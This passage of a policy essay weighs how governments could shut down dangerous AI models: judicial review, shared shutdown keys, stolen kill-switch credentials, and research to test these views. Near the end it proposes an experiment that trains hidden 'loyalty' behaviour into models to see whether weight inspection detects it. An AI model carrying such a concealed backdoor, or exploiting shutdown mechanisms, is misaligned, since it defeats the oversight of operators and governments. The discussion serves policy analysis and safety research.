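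A judge could approve each shutdown beforehand or review it soon afterwards. An invented example shows what is at stake in this choice. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a day, wrongly shutting down a safe one costs 4 units a day, and a judge takes two days to reach the right decision. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Waiting for the judge has an expected cost of 20*p*. Acting at once, with the judge reviewing the order two days later, has an expected cost of 8(1 − *p*). It is better to act first if

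8(1 − *p*) < 20*p*, or *p* > 8/28 ≈ 29%.

Without review, a mistaken shutdown that lasted 18 days would cause 72 units of harm rather than 8. Acting immediately would then be better than waiting for a judge only if the government was at least 78% sure of the danger. Quick review therefore makes emergency action easier to justify, and it also protects users. But after two days, a judge may not understand the technical evidence or may have seen only the government's side.

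Shared keys prevent one official or company from acting alone, but a few holders could still agree, without legal authority, to cut everyone off by refusing to renew. Requiring each holder to publish its reasons for refusing, and letting a court order a renewal, would add judicial review but give the court's government more control than the other holders might accept.

Any of these systems could fail if somebody stole the means to operate it. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US government design for encryption hardware that officials could unlock, and opponents warned that criminals or spies might exploit the same access. Someone who stole a cloud company's shutdown credentials could likewise stop a model that thousands of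 hospitals relied on. Giving each operator a separate switch would reduce the danger, but coordinating a justified shutdown would then take longer.

### Evidence that would distinguish the views

Researchers could use the suspension of Fable 5 to measure how useful open models are when a provider disappears. They could ask companies that had relied on Fable 5 how soon they resumed work, which model they used and whether they later returned. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension began, so some companies would have tried it even without the suspension. A comparison group of companies that relied on another closed model would help to separate the effect of the suspension from that of the release. For example, if 15% of Fable's customers adopted GLM-5.2 during those weeks and 6% of the comparison group did, the suspension might account for about nine percentage points.

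Tests of Sharma's view should measure how hard it is to leave a model family. Every year, a few ministries could move a working system from a Chinese base model to an American or European one, and record how much time and money the move took and what stopped working. If the move still took a few weeks after five years, free weights would have left the ministries fairly independent. If it took longer each year, her comparison with telecommunications would look much stronger.

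Researchers could also test whether inspecting a model's weights would expose a hidden loyalty. One team would train secret behaviour into some models and leave others unaltered. Several independent teams would then look for it, half with the weights and half with only a hosted interface. If both groups found it equally often, the ability to inspect weights would be a poor argument for publishing them as a protection against this kind of insider.

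The gap between open and closed models also needs to be measured separately for different kinds of work. If open models were seven weeks behind on average but two years behind in cybersecurity, the average would reassure a ministry that uses them to write letters, but not one that uses them to defend a power grid against attackers with access to the better model.

To help reveal abuse, governments could publish every shutdown order and informal request, with the reason, the duration and the result of any appeal, keeping technical details secret where necessary. Developers could do the same for accounts they close on safety grounds. The case for copies that nobody can switch off would be stronger if courts often found that officials had acted on weak evidence, and weaker if orders were rare and well founded and quick review corrected the mistakes.
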